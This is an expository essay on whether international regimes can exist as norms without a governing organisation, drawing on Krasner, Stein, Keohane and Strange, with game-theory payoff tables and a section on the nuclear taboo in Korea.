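# Whether international regimes can exist as norms without a governing organisation

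## What is an international regime, and what is an organisation?

An international regime is a set of shared rules and expectations that shapes what states do in one area, such as trade, missile exports or the protection of the ozone layer. An international organisation is a body with staff, offices and a budget. The two often occur together, and everyday speech blurs the difference. "The WTO", for example, can mean the rules of world trade or the officials of the World Trade Organization in Geneva who administer them. In 1982 the political scientist Arthur Stein argued that either can exist without the other.

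Scholars of trade and arms have long asked whether norms alone can restrain states. The question now matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments discuss common rules for these models because a model built in one country can do damage in many, for instance by helping people mount cyberattacks or make weapons, and because each government fears that restraining itself alone would only let a rival take the lead.

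### Order without a world government

Scholars of international relations call the world of states an anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states, not that the world is chaotic. There is no world legislature, no police force that can arrest a government for breaking its word, and in general no court that can try a state without its consent. A shopkeeper cheated by a supplier can sue, but a cheated government has to rely on its own strength, its allies, or the other side's wish to keep doing business. Stein described such states as "ultimately able to depend only on themselves".

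Yet a good deal of order exists. Goods cross borders at known tariff rates, and even enemies mostly leave each other's embassies alone. The idea of a regime let scholars describe that order without assuming that a central body produces it.

Nearly everyone in the field starts from the definition in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982), which describes a regime as "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge" within one area of international relations. All four may be explicit or implicit, so the definition allows for regimes that nobody has written down. Expectations converge when each government expects the others to behave in a certain way, knows that they expect the same of it, and plans accordingly.

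### The four parts, in the case of trade

Krasner defines principles as beliefs about fact, cause and effect, and what is right. The trade regime rests on the belief that countries do better when goods move between them with few obstacles. In *Understanding the WTO*, the WTO (2003) described the system's overriding purpose as helping trade to flow as freely as possible, provided there are no undesirable side-effects.

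Norms are standards of behaviour, expressed as rights and obligations. The best-known norm in trade is most-favoured-nation treatment, which, despite its name, forbids favouring one member over the others. A country that lowers a duty for one member has to lower it for all of them. Exceptions include free trade areas and special access for developing countries.

Rules are specific instructions. Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that has governed trade in goods since 1948, requires each member to extend its best tariff treatment to the like products of all other members "immediately and unconditionally", as Japan's economy ministry, METI, summarises it. Tariff "bindings", which cap the duties a country may charge, are more specific still. A government can raise a cap only after negotiating with its trading partners, and it may have to compensate them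 for lost trade.

Decision-making procedures are the prevailing practices for making collective choices. According to the WTO's *Who we are* (2024), member governments make all major decisions together, normally by consensus. Consensus is a weaker requirement than unanimous support. The Hinrich Foundation's *How does the WTO's consensus-based decision-making process work?* explains that consensus exists when no member present formally objects, and that the WTO took over this practice from GATT.

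The boundaries between the four elements are not sharp. The WTO's guide calls most-favoured-nation treatment a principle, Krasner calls it a norm, and Article I turns it into a rule. Oran Young, another contributor to the 1982 issue, complained a few years later that the elements are hard to tell apart and often overlap (recounted in Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, 1996). The complaint is fair, but the distinction is useful in one respect. Krasner used it to separate change within a regime from change of the regime itself. If governments alter the rules or procedures but keep the principles and norms, the regime continues. If they abandon the principles and norms, the regime is replaced by a new one or disappears.

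People can disagree about whether a policy is an exception within a regime or the start of a new one. Industrial countries treated the preferential tariffs they gave developing countries as a temporary departure from non-discrimination. Speakers for the developing countries wanted redistribution and equity to replace non-discrimination as the basic norm, so they saw the same tariffs as the start of a different regime.

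A similar argument is going on now. The United States' *On WTO Reform* (2025), a communication to the other members, lists most-favoured-nation treatment among the issues that reform must address, and Third World Resurgence quotes it as calling the norm "unsuitable for this era". The Centre for European Reform (2026) described a follow-up paper of March 2026 as a direct challenge to the system's core principle. If Washington prevailed, the trade regime of the past eighty years would have ended by Krasner's test, even if the WTO's headquarters, staff and consensus procedure carried on as before.

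### What makes something an organisation

Young distinguished regimes from organisations in an essay for E-International Relations marking the thirtieth anniversary of the 1982 issue. He defined institutions as sets of rights, rules and decision-making procedures, and regimes as institutions that deal with one issue or region. He defined organisations as "material entities that have offices, personnel, budgets, and legal personality". The WTO fits this description. In 2003 it had a secretariat of 550 people and a budget of 154 million Swiss francs.

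Legal personality, one of the items on Young's list, means that a body can hold rights and duties of its own under international law. It can conclude treaties, bear responsibility for breaking its obligations, and bring claims against states. *Back to Basics* (Daugirdas and Linos, 2023) gives the definition of an international organisation that most international lawyers use. States make an agreement that sets up at least one organ with a "will of its own", and the organisation operates under international law rather than the law of a particular country. That will may come from a secretariat with some independence, or from a council that can outvote individual members.

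An organisation can hire inspectors or publish a report that a member dislikes, but a regime is a set of principles and rules and, as Hasenclever and colleagues point out, has no capacity to act. When a regime requires action, states have to take it themselves or find a body to do so. That body need not belong to the regime. Young's example is the agreement to protect the ozone layer, which depends on the United Nations Environment Programme, a separate organisation. He adds that some regimes have no organisation at all, so he wanted scholars to investigate the relationship between regimes and organisations case by case instead of settling it by definition.

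### Binding, written, administered

A rule can be legally binding, written down, or administered by a standing body, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them.

The United States, the Soviet Union and the states of Europe agreed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 at a diplomatic conference that had no permanent organisation behind it. The Act has no legal force, and Daugirdas and Linos cite it as a prominent example of a non-binding document that was influential, above all on human rights. Customary international law, by contrast, is binding even without a treaty text. It consists of practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them to. It protected foreign envoys for centuries before states wrote the rules into a convention in 1961.

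A standing body is weak evidence of legal force. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has an executive secretary and a staff of 65, but no treaty created it and its recommendations are not law. Governments follow them in good part because they fear losing access to financial markets that the United States controls. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which grew out of the Helsinki conference, has institutions and field operations, but its participating states have openly disputed whether it is legally an international organisation.

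A regime is "institutionalised" if it has explicit rules and set procedures, such as those for inspection or for admitting members. An institutionalised regime does not need to have an organisation.

### From unwritten norm to formal body

With these properties separated, one can lay out the forms that cooperation takes.

| Form | Example | In writing? | Legally binding text? | Standing body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
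| Unwritten norm | The superpowers' respect for each other's spheres of influence after 1945 | No | No | No |
| Declaration | Helsinki Final Act | Yes | No | No |
| Treaty without a secretariat | The Eurogroup of euro-area finance ministers, since 2009 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Informal intergovernmental organisation | Missile Technology Control Regime | Yes | No | No, only recurrent meetings |
| Formal organisation | World Trade Organization | Yes | Yes | Yes |

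The order reflects how much continuing organisation the states have built, and more organisation does not always mean more legal force. The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, have signed no treaty, so they are less legally bound than the parties to one. But they meet regularly, and all 35 have undertaken to apply a common export policy to a detailed list of missile equipment and technology.

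That makes it a typical informal intergovernmental organisation, which *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) defines by three features. High-level representatives of at least three states take part, they share explicit expectations but have no formal treaty, and they meet repeatedly without a secretariat or headquarters. Someone must still organise the meetings, and in the G20, the forum of large economies, a rotating chair provides a temporary secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal counted 149 such bodies, beginning with the Concert of Europe in 1815. They also listed 235 close calls, which shows that the categories are ideal types and that sorting real cases takes judgement.

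GATT is one of the cases that are hard to classify. It was a treaty and was never recognised as an organisation under international law, but an unofficial organisation of the same name soon developed around it and lasted until the WTO replaced it in 1995.

The Financial Action Task Force has moved in the same direction. The G7 governments launched it in 1989 as a five-year initiative; its mandate is now open-ended, and 205 jurisdictions participate in some capacity. Daugirdas and Linos found that most of the cross-border networks celebrated in the early 2000s had also acquired wider memberships and firmer secretariats. Vabulas and Snidal, however, found that informal bodies usually stay informal for long periods. The two studies covered different kinds of bodies, which probably explains most of the difference in their findings. Vabulas and Snidal excluded networks of lower-level officials,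 while Daugirdas and Linos started with such networks, including those of police and financial regulators.

### When does a regime exist?

Because written rules are easier to find than shared expectations, the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a leaner definition than Krasner's, in which regimes are institutions with explicit rules that governments have agreed on. Hasenclever and colleagues note that this definition excludes unwritten regimes, but they suggest the loss may not be great, given how hard it is to establish that an unwritten regime exists. The loss is serious for anyone asking whether norms can suffice on their own, though, because the definition settles half of that question in advance.

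Levy, Young and Zurn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, offer a more useful scheme, which classifies regimes by how formal their rules are and how far expectations converge. A "dead letter" regime has written rules that few governments expect others to keep; their example is the string of truces in Bosnia in the 1990s. A "tacit" regime, such as the superpowers' spheres of influence, has strong expectations but no formal rules. A "classic" regime, such as GATT, has both. To tell whether behaviour follows the rules, they look for three signs: clear violations are the exception, injured parties protest by appealing to the rules, and violators do not deny that the rules exist.

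An observer who infers a regime from how states behave, and then uses the regime to explain that behaviour, has explained nothing. The last two signs, complaints and excuses, help avoid this because they provide evidence other than the behaviour being explained. Krasner made a similar point about diplomacy, noting that spies who pose as diplomats do so secretly and so leave the norm intact.

Regular behaviour may also have nothing to do with norms. In the 1982 issue, Robert Jervis refused to call the limits both sides observed in the Korean War a regime, because they reflected short-run calculation and changed with it. Susan Strange, in the same issue, similarly thought that regimes in general reflect power and interest and collapse when either shifts. Stein's test is narrower than Krasner's and depends on whether behaviour results from joint decisions.

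### Three terms from game theory

Stein's case, and much of the later work, uses a few ideas from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Take two countries that trade with each other. Each can keep its tariffs low or raise them. Suppose both governments score the results in the same way, with higher numbers better: 4 for raising tariffs while the other stays open, 3 if both stay open, 2 if both raise tariffs, and 1 for staying open alone. (Many economists would say that a country which raises its tariffs mostly hurts itself. The scores stand for what governments want, which is often to please domestic producers.)

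If the other country stays open, raising tariffs brings 4 instead of 3. If the other raises its tariffs, doing the same brings 2 instead of 1. Raising tariffs is therefore a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best for an actor whatever the others do. Both countries raise them, and the result is an *equilibrium* because neither can do better by changing its own choice alone. A country that lowered its tariffs would drop from 2 to 1. Both would prefer the 3 they would have scored had both stayed open, but neither can bring that about by itself. Economists call such an outcome Pareto-suboptimal, and this pattern is known as the prisoner's dilemma.

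Other situations have no dominant strategy. The best side of the road to drive on depends on which side everyone else uses. Everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, so once drivers have settled on one, nobody gains by switching. Krasner remarked that little more is needed than the agreement itself. He also doubted that such a bare convention, with no principle or norm behind it, should be called a regime. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The best move again depends on what the other driver does, but a misjudgement is a disaster for both.

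A regime cannot help when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, because there is no alternative that both would prefer. Jervis thought that security was closer to this pattern than most economic matters, and so had few regimes. Vabulas and Snidal's count complicates his view, since 32 per cent of their informal bodies deal mainly with security, compared with 4 per cent of formal organisations. However, some of those bodies bring together states that already agree, and regular meetings between such states are weaker evidence of a security regime than restraint between rivals.

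## Why did Arthur Stein hold that each can exist without the other?

Governments had been building international institutions for more than a hundred years, and Stein wanted to explain why self-interested states set up common rules at all. The two main schools in his field made this hard to explain. Realists, who think states compete for security because nobody else will protect them, dismissed international institutions as irrelevant. Liberals, in the economists' sense, expected self-interested exchange to produce good results without regulation, as it does in a well-functioning market. Both views imply that states don't need an institution that matches what they already want and will ignore one that doesn't.

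Stein argued that a selfish state sometimes does better by deciding jointly with others than by deciding alone. He published this argument in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982) and reprinted the article with slight changes as the second chapter of *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990). For the argument to have any content, "regime" could not mean everything that happens in an area such as trade, or just the bodies that states set up. In the article's abstract, he called for a concept covering "more than international organizations and less than all international relations".

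### Joint and independent decisions

In Stein's definition, a regime exists when a regular pattern of state behaviour results from joint rather than independent decisions. He took his account of joint decisions from the political theorist Robert Goodin. In a joint decision, all the parties help determine what each of them will do, so they must have dealt with one another beforehand. The definition does not require a treaty text, a secretariat or a headquarters.

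In an arms race, each side buys missiles because the other did, and both can predict what comes next. The behaviour is regular and each choice depends on the other's, but there is no regime because each government still decides alone. If the two sign an agreement that lets both build up to a ceiling, they have a regime, because any further growth follows from a joint decision. Stein remarks that most arms control agreements had been agreements on "controlled escalation". Since arsenals may keep growing with or without a regime, counting missiles is not enough to show whether one exists.

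This test is demanding and hard to apply to unwritten norms. Historians can usually find out what governments settled in negotiations, but when two rivals slid into a habit of mutual restraint, it may be impossible to say whether they decided anything together.

Stein also describes situations in which states have no reason to decide jointly. In some, such as barter or disaster relief, each state gets what it most wants by acting alone. In others, one side gets its favourite result and has nothing to bargain for, while the other is stuck with a poor one. His example is "voluntary" export restraints, under which a country limits its own sales abroad to satisfy an importer. Extradition is less clear-cut. Both states most prefer mutual extradition, but each will hand over fugitives only if it trusts the other to do the same. Some nineteenth-century states were satisfied with informal assurances,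 while others insisted on treaties. Stein thinks such treaties provide only reassurance, though he allows in a footnote that one might call them "assurance regimes".

That leaves two situations in which self-interest does point towards joint decisions.

### When each side gains by cheating

In a dilemma of common interests, parties who choose separately all end up worse off than if they had all shown restraint, yet each gains by cheating. Overfishing is one of Stein's examples. Suppose two countries, A and B, fish the same sea, and each can either limit its catch or take all it can. The scores below are illustrative and not Stein's own. A's score comes first in each pair.

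| | B restrains itself | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the tariff example. Cheating is the dominant strategy for both countries, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Each would rather see the fish disappear than restrain itself while the other takes them all.

If the two countries now promise each other to limit their catches, the scores stay the same, and each can still gain 2 by breaking the promise while the other keeps it. Deterring this requires a penalty, such as losing access to the other country's ports. If cheating is always noticed, the loss has to exceed 2 to outweigh the gain. If only half of all cheating is noticed, the loss has to exceed 4, and if none is noticed, no penalty is large enough.

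The remedy, which Stein calls collaboration, requires the parties to define what counts as cheating and each to be confident that it would spot a breach at once. He cites the SALT agreements on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, which had verification procedures, and the International Coffee Agreement, which divided up the market and had an elaborate system for checking compliance. He doubts that repeated dealings alone could replace such an agreement.

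Collaboration benefits those who collaborate but may harm everyone else. Stein points out that the public is better off if the two prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma fail to cooperate, and that customers gain when a few large firms fail to fix prices.

### When a convention is enough

In a dilemma of common aversions, everyone wants to avoid some outcome but may prefer different ways of avoiding it. Stein gives Western Europe's common railway gauge, the distance between the rails, as one example of a solution. Two countries, A and B, whose lines meet at the border might both want trains to run through, but A already owns broad-gauge rolling stock and B owns narrow-gauge.

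| | B builds broad | B builds narrow |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds broad** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A builds narrow** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Neither country has a dominant strategy. If each chooses a gauge by tossing a coin, the tracks fail to match half the time and each country scores an average of 0.75. Both do better by agreeing on either gauge, since even the country that likes that gauge less scores 1.

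Once both have built broad, B may still wish they had chosen narrow. But if B switches alone, even in secret, its payoff falls from 1 to 0. Stein calls such a rule self-enforcing, because breaking it immediately hurts whoever does so, even if nobody responds. The economist Lester Telser had used the term more loosely, for agreements that hold because a cheat fears what the others will do later. A well-policed fishing agreement could be self-enforcing in Telser's sense but not in Stein's, because a cheat gains until somebody reacts.

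With nobody tempted to cheat, nobody needs to keep watch. A convention is enough, and Stein writes that "institutions are not required".

The parties can still fight over which convention to adopt. B might start laying narrow track and wait for A to follow. B loses a point for as long as A holds out, but if A gives way, B gains a point for as long as the new gauge lasts. Such a breach is a public attempt to force a change, unlike hidden overfishing. Stein uses cars at a crossroads to describe two ways of settling the matter. The rule can depend on who the drivers are, so that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens, which he calls "coordination for the powerful". Or it can depend on circumstances, so that the car on the right goes first. Under the second rule each driver gets priority about half the time, which would average 1.5 for both with the scores above.

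The case for regimes without organisations is therefore much stronger for coordination than for collaboration. In a footnote to the article, Stein concedes that collaboration regimes are more likely to be institutionalised, because they have to be enforced. An institutionalised regime still need not have an organisation. Two governments, for example, can agree on inspections and carry them out themselves. But doing all its own checking becomes less attractive to each government as the number of parties grows and cheating gets harder to see.

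### Air traffic and radio

One of Stein's own examples of coordination involves an organisation. The International Civil Aviation Organization requires every flight control centre to have enough English speakers on duty to talk to foreign pilots who do not speak the local language. A Mexican pilot may speak Spanish to a controller in Madrid, but a pilot and controller who share no other language use English. Both want to avoid an air disaster, and any shared language serves that purpose.

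The example suggests that coordination in practice involves more than picking an equilibrium, which is consistent with Stein's claim that coordination can do without an organisation. Somebody has to write the rule down, tell new airlines about it and revise it. What looks like pure coordination here also includes a small temptation to cheat. A rule that requires spending is rarely as self-enforcing as one about which side of the road to use. A country that employed too few English-speaking controllers would save on wages, and foreign passengers would bear part of the risk.

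Radio shows how one kind of dilemma can turn into the other. Two stations on the same frequency drown each other out, and while there were free frequencies, it made sense to move to one. International meetings allocated parts of the spectrum to particular uses, and countries claimed frequencies within those parts and registered the claims with an international board. Others sometimes used a registered frequency when it was idle, as the Soviet Union did for its propaganda broadcasts. The rules did not permit this, but other states tolerated it. By the late 1970s many more states existed and the spectrum had filled up. For a newly independent country without a good frequency, giving way now meant having no station, so it would rather cause interference and hope that the other broadcaster gave up.

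The fishing table then fits broadcasting too. A side gets 0 if it stays silent while the other broadcasts, 1 if they jam each other, 3 if they share a timetable and 5 if it has a clear channel to itself. Interference worked as it had before, but convention was no longer enough. Stein reports that the newcomers demanded "planning", which in his terms is collaboration.

The two dilemmas thus describe what states want at a given time, and those wants can change for many reasons. Discoveries about how cholera, yellow fever and plague spread gave governments a common basis for quarantine rules, which they had previously used against commercial rivals. Military technology can change what states want too. If states could build only defensive weapons, an unarmed country would have nothing to fear from an armed neighbour, and the usual arms dilemma would not arise. Stein used this to explain why the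 same two states may share a regime in one area and be in open conflict in another.

### Can there be an organisation without a regime?

Stein also held that an organisation need not be a regime. His example is the United Nations, which he describes as a forum for discussion in which "mere membership in no way constrains independent decision making".

This is wrong as a statement about the UN Charter. Members agree in Article 25 to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions, and Chapter VII allows the Council to order economic sanctions that bind every member. When the Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, governments around the world stopped trade that many of them would have preferred to continue. In 2001 it required all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime. These patterns of behaviour follow from a joint decision,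 which the Council took under a procedure that every member had consented to on joining, so that part of the UN's work belongs to a regime by Stein's own test.

Stein's description was closer to the practice of his time. Before 1990 the UN Security Council had imposed mandatory sanctions on only two countries, Southern Rhodesia and South Africa. In *Cave! hic dragones* (1982), a hostile review of the whole idea of regimes published in the same journal issue, the British scholar Susan Strange observed that security had rested for thirty-five years on the balance between the superpowers and that Chapter VII was irrelevant to it. The General Assembly also fits Stein's description better than the Council does, because most of its resolutions are recommendations, whereas the Council, part of the same organisation, can bind every member state.

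Strange supplied better evidence for Stein's point than he did, though she did not mean to support him. Playing on the medical sense of "regimen", she remarked that patients often give up a regimen without getting rid of the doctor. International bodies likewise seldom disappear after governments stop following the rules. One of her examples was the International Monetary Fund. When members amended its articles in the 1970s to permit floating exchange rates, she thought they were merely recognising that each government would choose its own policy. If she was right, the Fund became an organisation without a regime, at least for exchange rates. Governments no longer decided exchange rate policy jointly, but the Fund kept its staff and offices and found new work with indebted developing countries.

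### When only the lead matters

So far each country has cared only about its own score, and Stein acknowledges that his theory depends on this. If each country instead cared only about its lead, meaning its own score minus its rival's, the fishing table would look like this.

| | B restrains itself | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 0, 0 | −5, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, −5 | 0, 0 |

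For A, the scores of 3, 5, 0 and 1 have become 0, 5, −5 and 0. Cheating is still the dominant strategy, but mutual cheating is now no worse than mutual restraint, because neither side leads in either case. They can't gain from an agreement, so they no longer have a reason to form a regime.

Rivalry also weakens the railway convention. If both countries build broad gauge, A leads by 1. B can erase that lead by switching to narrow, which ruins through traffic for both equally. A state that cared only about its lead would switch. Few states are that single-minded, so suppose instead that each country subtracts half of its rival's score from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 1.5 and mutual cheating 0.5, so an agreement is still worthwhile, but its benefit has fallen from 2 to 1. The gain from cheating on a partner who keeps its word has risen from 2 to 3.5. Some benefit remains as long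 as a state gives its rival's score less weight than its own, but as rivalry grows, the benefit of agreeing shrinks and the gain from cheating grows. An agreement between strong rivals would therefore need better monitoring than the same agreement between friends.

Stein gives one reason to think such rivalry cannot be universal. In a world of more than two states, not every pair can be in pure conflict, and the pairs that are not have a basis for regimes. This does little to show that the main rivals in an arms race have such a basis. In his 1982 article, Stein had used the standard treatment of arms as a prisoner's dilemma, but by 1990 he had moved some way from it. He stressed the competitive side of arms races and thought the prospects for arms control were bleak, except where one state was prepared to accept a somewhat inferior position.

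### Interests without norms

Stein argued that regimes can exist without organisations and, in a footnote, that they can also exist without principles. He thought it easy to conceive of "unprincipled regimes, such as OPEC", the association of oil-exporting countries. Its members jointly hold back production to keep the price up, though each could earn more by quietly selling extra oil while the others hold back. OPEC is a regime in Stein's sense because its members face a dilemma of common interests and decide jointly to escape it.

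OPEC is much less clearly a regime for Krasner, who wanted behaviour in a regime to reflect some sense of general obligation and not just short-term calculation. OPEC also has a secretariat in Vienna, so the example shows that a regime can exist without principles, but not that it can exist without an organisation.

Stein's argument supports the claim that regimes need no organisation, but not the claim that norms are enough. States keep to his regimes out of self-interest. A country that keeps to broad gauge, for example, does so to avoid a loss, not because it thinks the gauge is morally right. To show that a regime can exist as a set of norms, one would need cases in which states follow a rule because they think they ought to, including when breaking it would benefit them.

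Stein expected a regime to last as long as the pattern of interests behind it, but he gave several reasons why it might last longer. Governments reconsider their arrangements only now and then, and they have reason to keep an institution they may need again. Tradition can give rules a legitimacy of their own, and leaders who have had to trust one another may begin to take each other's interests into account. These reasons are plausible, but he didn't illustrate any of them with a case.

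### Keohane on information

Robert Keohane came closer to explaining why self-interested states would want norms. He began with a different question, which was why two governments would build a regime first when they could just make a deal to cut a tariff or stabilise an exchange rate.

Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, drew on the economics of market failure. Ronald Coase had shown that people whose actions harm one another can bargain to an efficient result if the law makes clear who is liable, everyone is fully informed, and bargaining costs nothing. Keohane argued that none of these conditions holds in world politics. If all three did, governments could settle everything case by case and regimes would be useless. A regime is therefore valuable to the extent that it makes up for what is missing. He thought regimes did little to establish liability reliably, but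 were much better at reducing the cost of negotiation and letting governments know what to expect of each other.

The argument about diplomatic effort can also be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose each separate deal takes 3 units of effort, or 1 within an established framework, and the framework takes 10 to set up. Two deals then take 6 units separately and 12 with the framework, so nobody would build it. Ten deals take 30 separately and 20 with it. The framework saves effort once there are more than five deals. Keohane expected more demand for regimes where issues are many and linked, for instance where a government can cut its industrial tariffs only if others cut their agricultural ones.

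A government that lacks the information to judge its partner will turn down deals that would benefit both. The partner may withhold information, promise what it cannot deliver, or lie. Similarly, used-car buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad may refuse to buy any. A regime that links many issues makes deception less attractive, because a government that cheats on one can suffer for it on the others.

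Keohane gave norms a function within this scheme. If every deal had to leave every party better off, governments would fail to agree on many useful packages, especially in a currency crisis or under a sudden military threat. Under a norm of what he called generalised commitment, a government helps now without a specific promise of return, on the assumption that others will help when it is in need. Self-interested states could want such a norm because it makes agreement easier over the long run. This explains why norms are useful, but Keohane said that other approaches were better at explaining how they develop, and he left out of his analysis the possibility that states come to value a norm for its own sake.

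His evidence is mixed on whether supplying information takes an organisation. He expected regimes with regular procedures to supply more information than loose ones, and so to be in greater demand, which is a reason for regimes to become more institutionalised over time. But much of the information he had in mind travelled through personal contact. Under GATT in its best years, and under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, officials in different capitals knew one another well and sometimes saw each other's supposedly confidential papers. An international staff may encourage such contacts without supplying the information exchanged through them.

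Stein objected that Keohane assumed governments wanted agreements and asked when they would also want regimes, whereas Stein thought the desire for agreements itself needed explaining. He also complained that Keohane never made clear whether every device for sharing information counts as a regime, even between states with no conflict of interest. The first objection is accurate but does not seriously weaken Keohane's argument, since Keohane stated the assumption openly and limited his claims accordingly. Keohane also quoted Stein with approval on the need to define cheating. The two accounts fit together fairly well. Stein explains why states would give up deciding alone, and Keohane explains why they would want a lasting framework for deciding jointly.

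### Strange's objections

Strange thought regime analysis was a mistake. She called it an American academic fad and said it was too static and so focused on governments that it left out private bodies such as the insurance market at Lloyd's of London. Two of these criticisms apply directly to Stein.

One of Strange's objections is that "regime" is a woolly word. Some contributors to the 1982 issue used it for agreed rules, usually run with the help of an organisation, and others for almost any fairly stable distribution of power. Strange argued that unless scholars agreed on what a regime is, they could not usefully agree on how regimes arise or end. The complaint is justified, but it applies less to Stein than to most of the other contributors. He too had objected that defining a regime as "the rules of the game" excludes nothing, and he narrowed the term by requiring joint decision. A later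 reply, *Cave 'Cave! Hic dragones'*, argues that Strange underrated the originality of the concept and exaggerated how far it tied its users to a static, state-centred picture of the world. E-IR's *International Regimes as Concept* defends the concept more modestly, arguing that the 1982 contributors were naming a kind of phenomenon, so it is misleading to speak of a single "regime theory" that might be true or false.

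Strange also objected that the word "regime" hides power. In everyday use, a regime is either a treatment a doctor prescribes or a government people obey, and both suggest discipline and authority. International arrangements have little of either. Strange thought the word made them sound orderly and generally welcome when they are only bargains. It also implies that everyone wants order, although many poorer countries wanted change. She proposed studying the bargains directly, including those between governments and companies, and asking who gets what.

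Stein and Keohane had both acknowledged power. Stein noted that somebody sets the scores in the table. The prisoners face their dilemma because a district attorney arranged it, and after 1945 the United States used rewards and pressure to shape the choices of Western European governments. Keohane wrote that powerful states impose many of the constraints under which others "voluntarily" agree. But both mention this early or in passing and then take the constraints as given. Strange wanted the constraints to be the main subject, and her criticism still has force on that point, because a table of scores can show that a weak state gains by accepting a rule but not why its alternatives were so poor.

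The dispute depends on whether regimes outlive the power behind them. Keohane believed that American dominance had eroded during the 1970s and that the regimes it supported had not promptly collapsed. He thought they lasted because the communication they made possible was valuable, and he argued in *After Hegemony* that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Strange thought American power had barely declined, since the dollar still dominated international finance and Washington had chosen to give markets more freedom. She also argued that governments had been abandoning common rules for private deals, even though the organisations stayed open. If she was right about American power, any regime that survived the decade might have done so because its sponsor was still strong. The 1970s cannot settle the dispute because the two sides disagree about whether power had shifted. A clearer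 test would be a rule that held back a powerful state when it had both the means and a reason to break it.

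## Can an unwritten norm restrain states with no body behind it?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nuclear-armed states have since fought long wars against enemies without nuclear weapons, and lost some of them. No organisation administers a rule against nuclear use. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans such use outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that use would generally be unlawful, though it could not say whether that held for a state defending its survival.

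If a norm helped to produce this record, it restrained very powerful states when they had the means and some reason to break it. A government that refuses to use its strongest weapon may lose a war, whereas one that keeps to a common railway gauge gives up little. But it is hard to show that a norm played any part in the record.

### The problem of proof

Fear of retaliation, a shortage of bombs or a lack of suitable targets could also explain non-use, and it could be partly luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders faced ten crises in which they might have used a nuclear weapon, and that without any norm the chance of use was 10 per cent each time. The chance of no use in all ten would be 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. The record of non-use is therefore weak evidence of a norm.

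A breach would not by itself show that the norm does not exist. Kratochwil and Ruggie (1986), in *International organization*, noted that drunk driving breaks the law but does not show that there is no law, even if half the population does it. Whether a norm survives a violation depends largely on how the community judges and responds to it.

Kratochwil and Ruggie thought that scholars of regimes contradicted themselves when they defined regimes by shared expectations, as Krasner did, and then tried to detect them from behaviour alone. Players in a game-theory table can communicate only through their moves, but governments can also explain themselves, and Kratochwil and Ruggie regarded these explanations as essential evidence. It matters how a state justifies its conduct, whether it pleads for understanding or admits guilt, and whether others accept what it says. Behaviour is enough on its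 own only when violations are widespread, persistent and unexcused.

Kratochwil and Ruggie's example is France in 1968. After the unrest in May, the French government took emergency measures against imports and asked its trading partners for sympathy and understanding. It got both from GATT, although neither the facts nor GATT's rules gave it good grounds. Kratochwil and Ruggie thought the episode showed the regime working, because France accepted that it owed the others an explanation. Other scholars had treated it as a sign that respect for the trade rules was eroding. The case is still ambiguous, since partners who accept a poor excuse may respect the rule or may want the same indulgence later. Governments also lie, and powerful ones find it easier to have their excuses accepted. Kratochwil and Ruggie granted both points and replied that scholars should treat what governments say as carefully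 as any other evidence.

Nuclear weapons pose a special problem for this method because no state has used them since 1945, so none has had to excuse breaking the supposed rule. The closest substitutes for such excuses are reactions to nuclear threats and the private arguments of officials deciding whether to use the weapons.

### What would separate a taboo from other causes?

Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) examines the American record of arguments over using nuclear weapons. She defined a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition, and stressed that it is a belief about non-use rather than non-use itself. She chose wars in which the United States could have used nuclear weapons without much fear of nuclear retaliation, so deterrence could not easily explain why it didn't. Rival explanations then predict that the documents will show different reasons for that restraint.

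| Explanation | Reasons one would expect officials to give in private |
|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy or its allies would strike back |
| Military uselessness | There are too few bombs or targets, or the weapons would not decide the battle |
| Long-term consequences | Other states would copy the example or seek nuclear weapons |
| A norm that others hold | Allies, voters and neutral countries would be outraged |
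| A norm that the officials hold | Use would be wrong, whatever it achieved |

Tannenwald calls a norm's effect "instrumental" when leaders count other people's disapproval as a reason not to use the weapon, and "substantive" when they share the disapproval. Both effects restrain leaders, but a leader restrained only by other people's disapproval might use the weapon if he could avoid the blame.

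Officials who want to look principled have a reason to talk about morality, so their moral statements are less convincing than complaints about a taboo from people who wanted to be rid of it. Tannenwald found many such complaints.

### Korea, 1950–53

The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 but could do little to threaten the United States with it. In late 1950 Chinese troops entered the Korean War and American forces faced a possible defeat. President Truman's senior generals gave military reasons for not using atomic weapons. The stockpile was small and they wanted to keep it for Europe, they saw few useful targets in Korea, and they thought a bomb that failed to decide the battle would no longer deter anyone. Officials also expected outrage. One at the State Department warned that even if an atomic attack did no more damage than a conventional one, world opinion would react very differently.

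Truman accidentally tested that reaction in November 1950, when he left the impression at a press conference that atomic weapons were under active consideration. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington to discuss it. This is evidence of the kind Kratochwil and Ruggie asked for, although an ally who feared a wider war had reason to be alarmed even without a norm.

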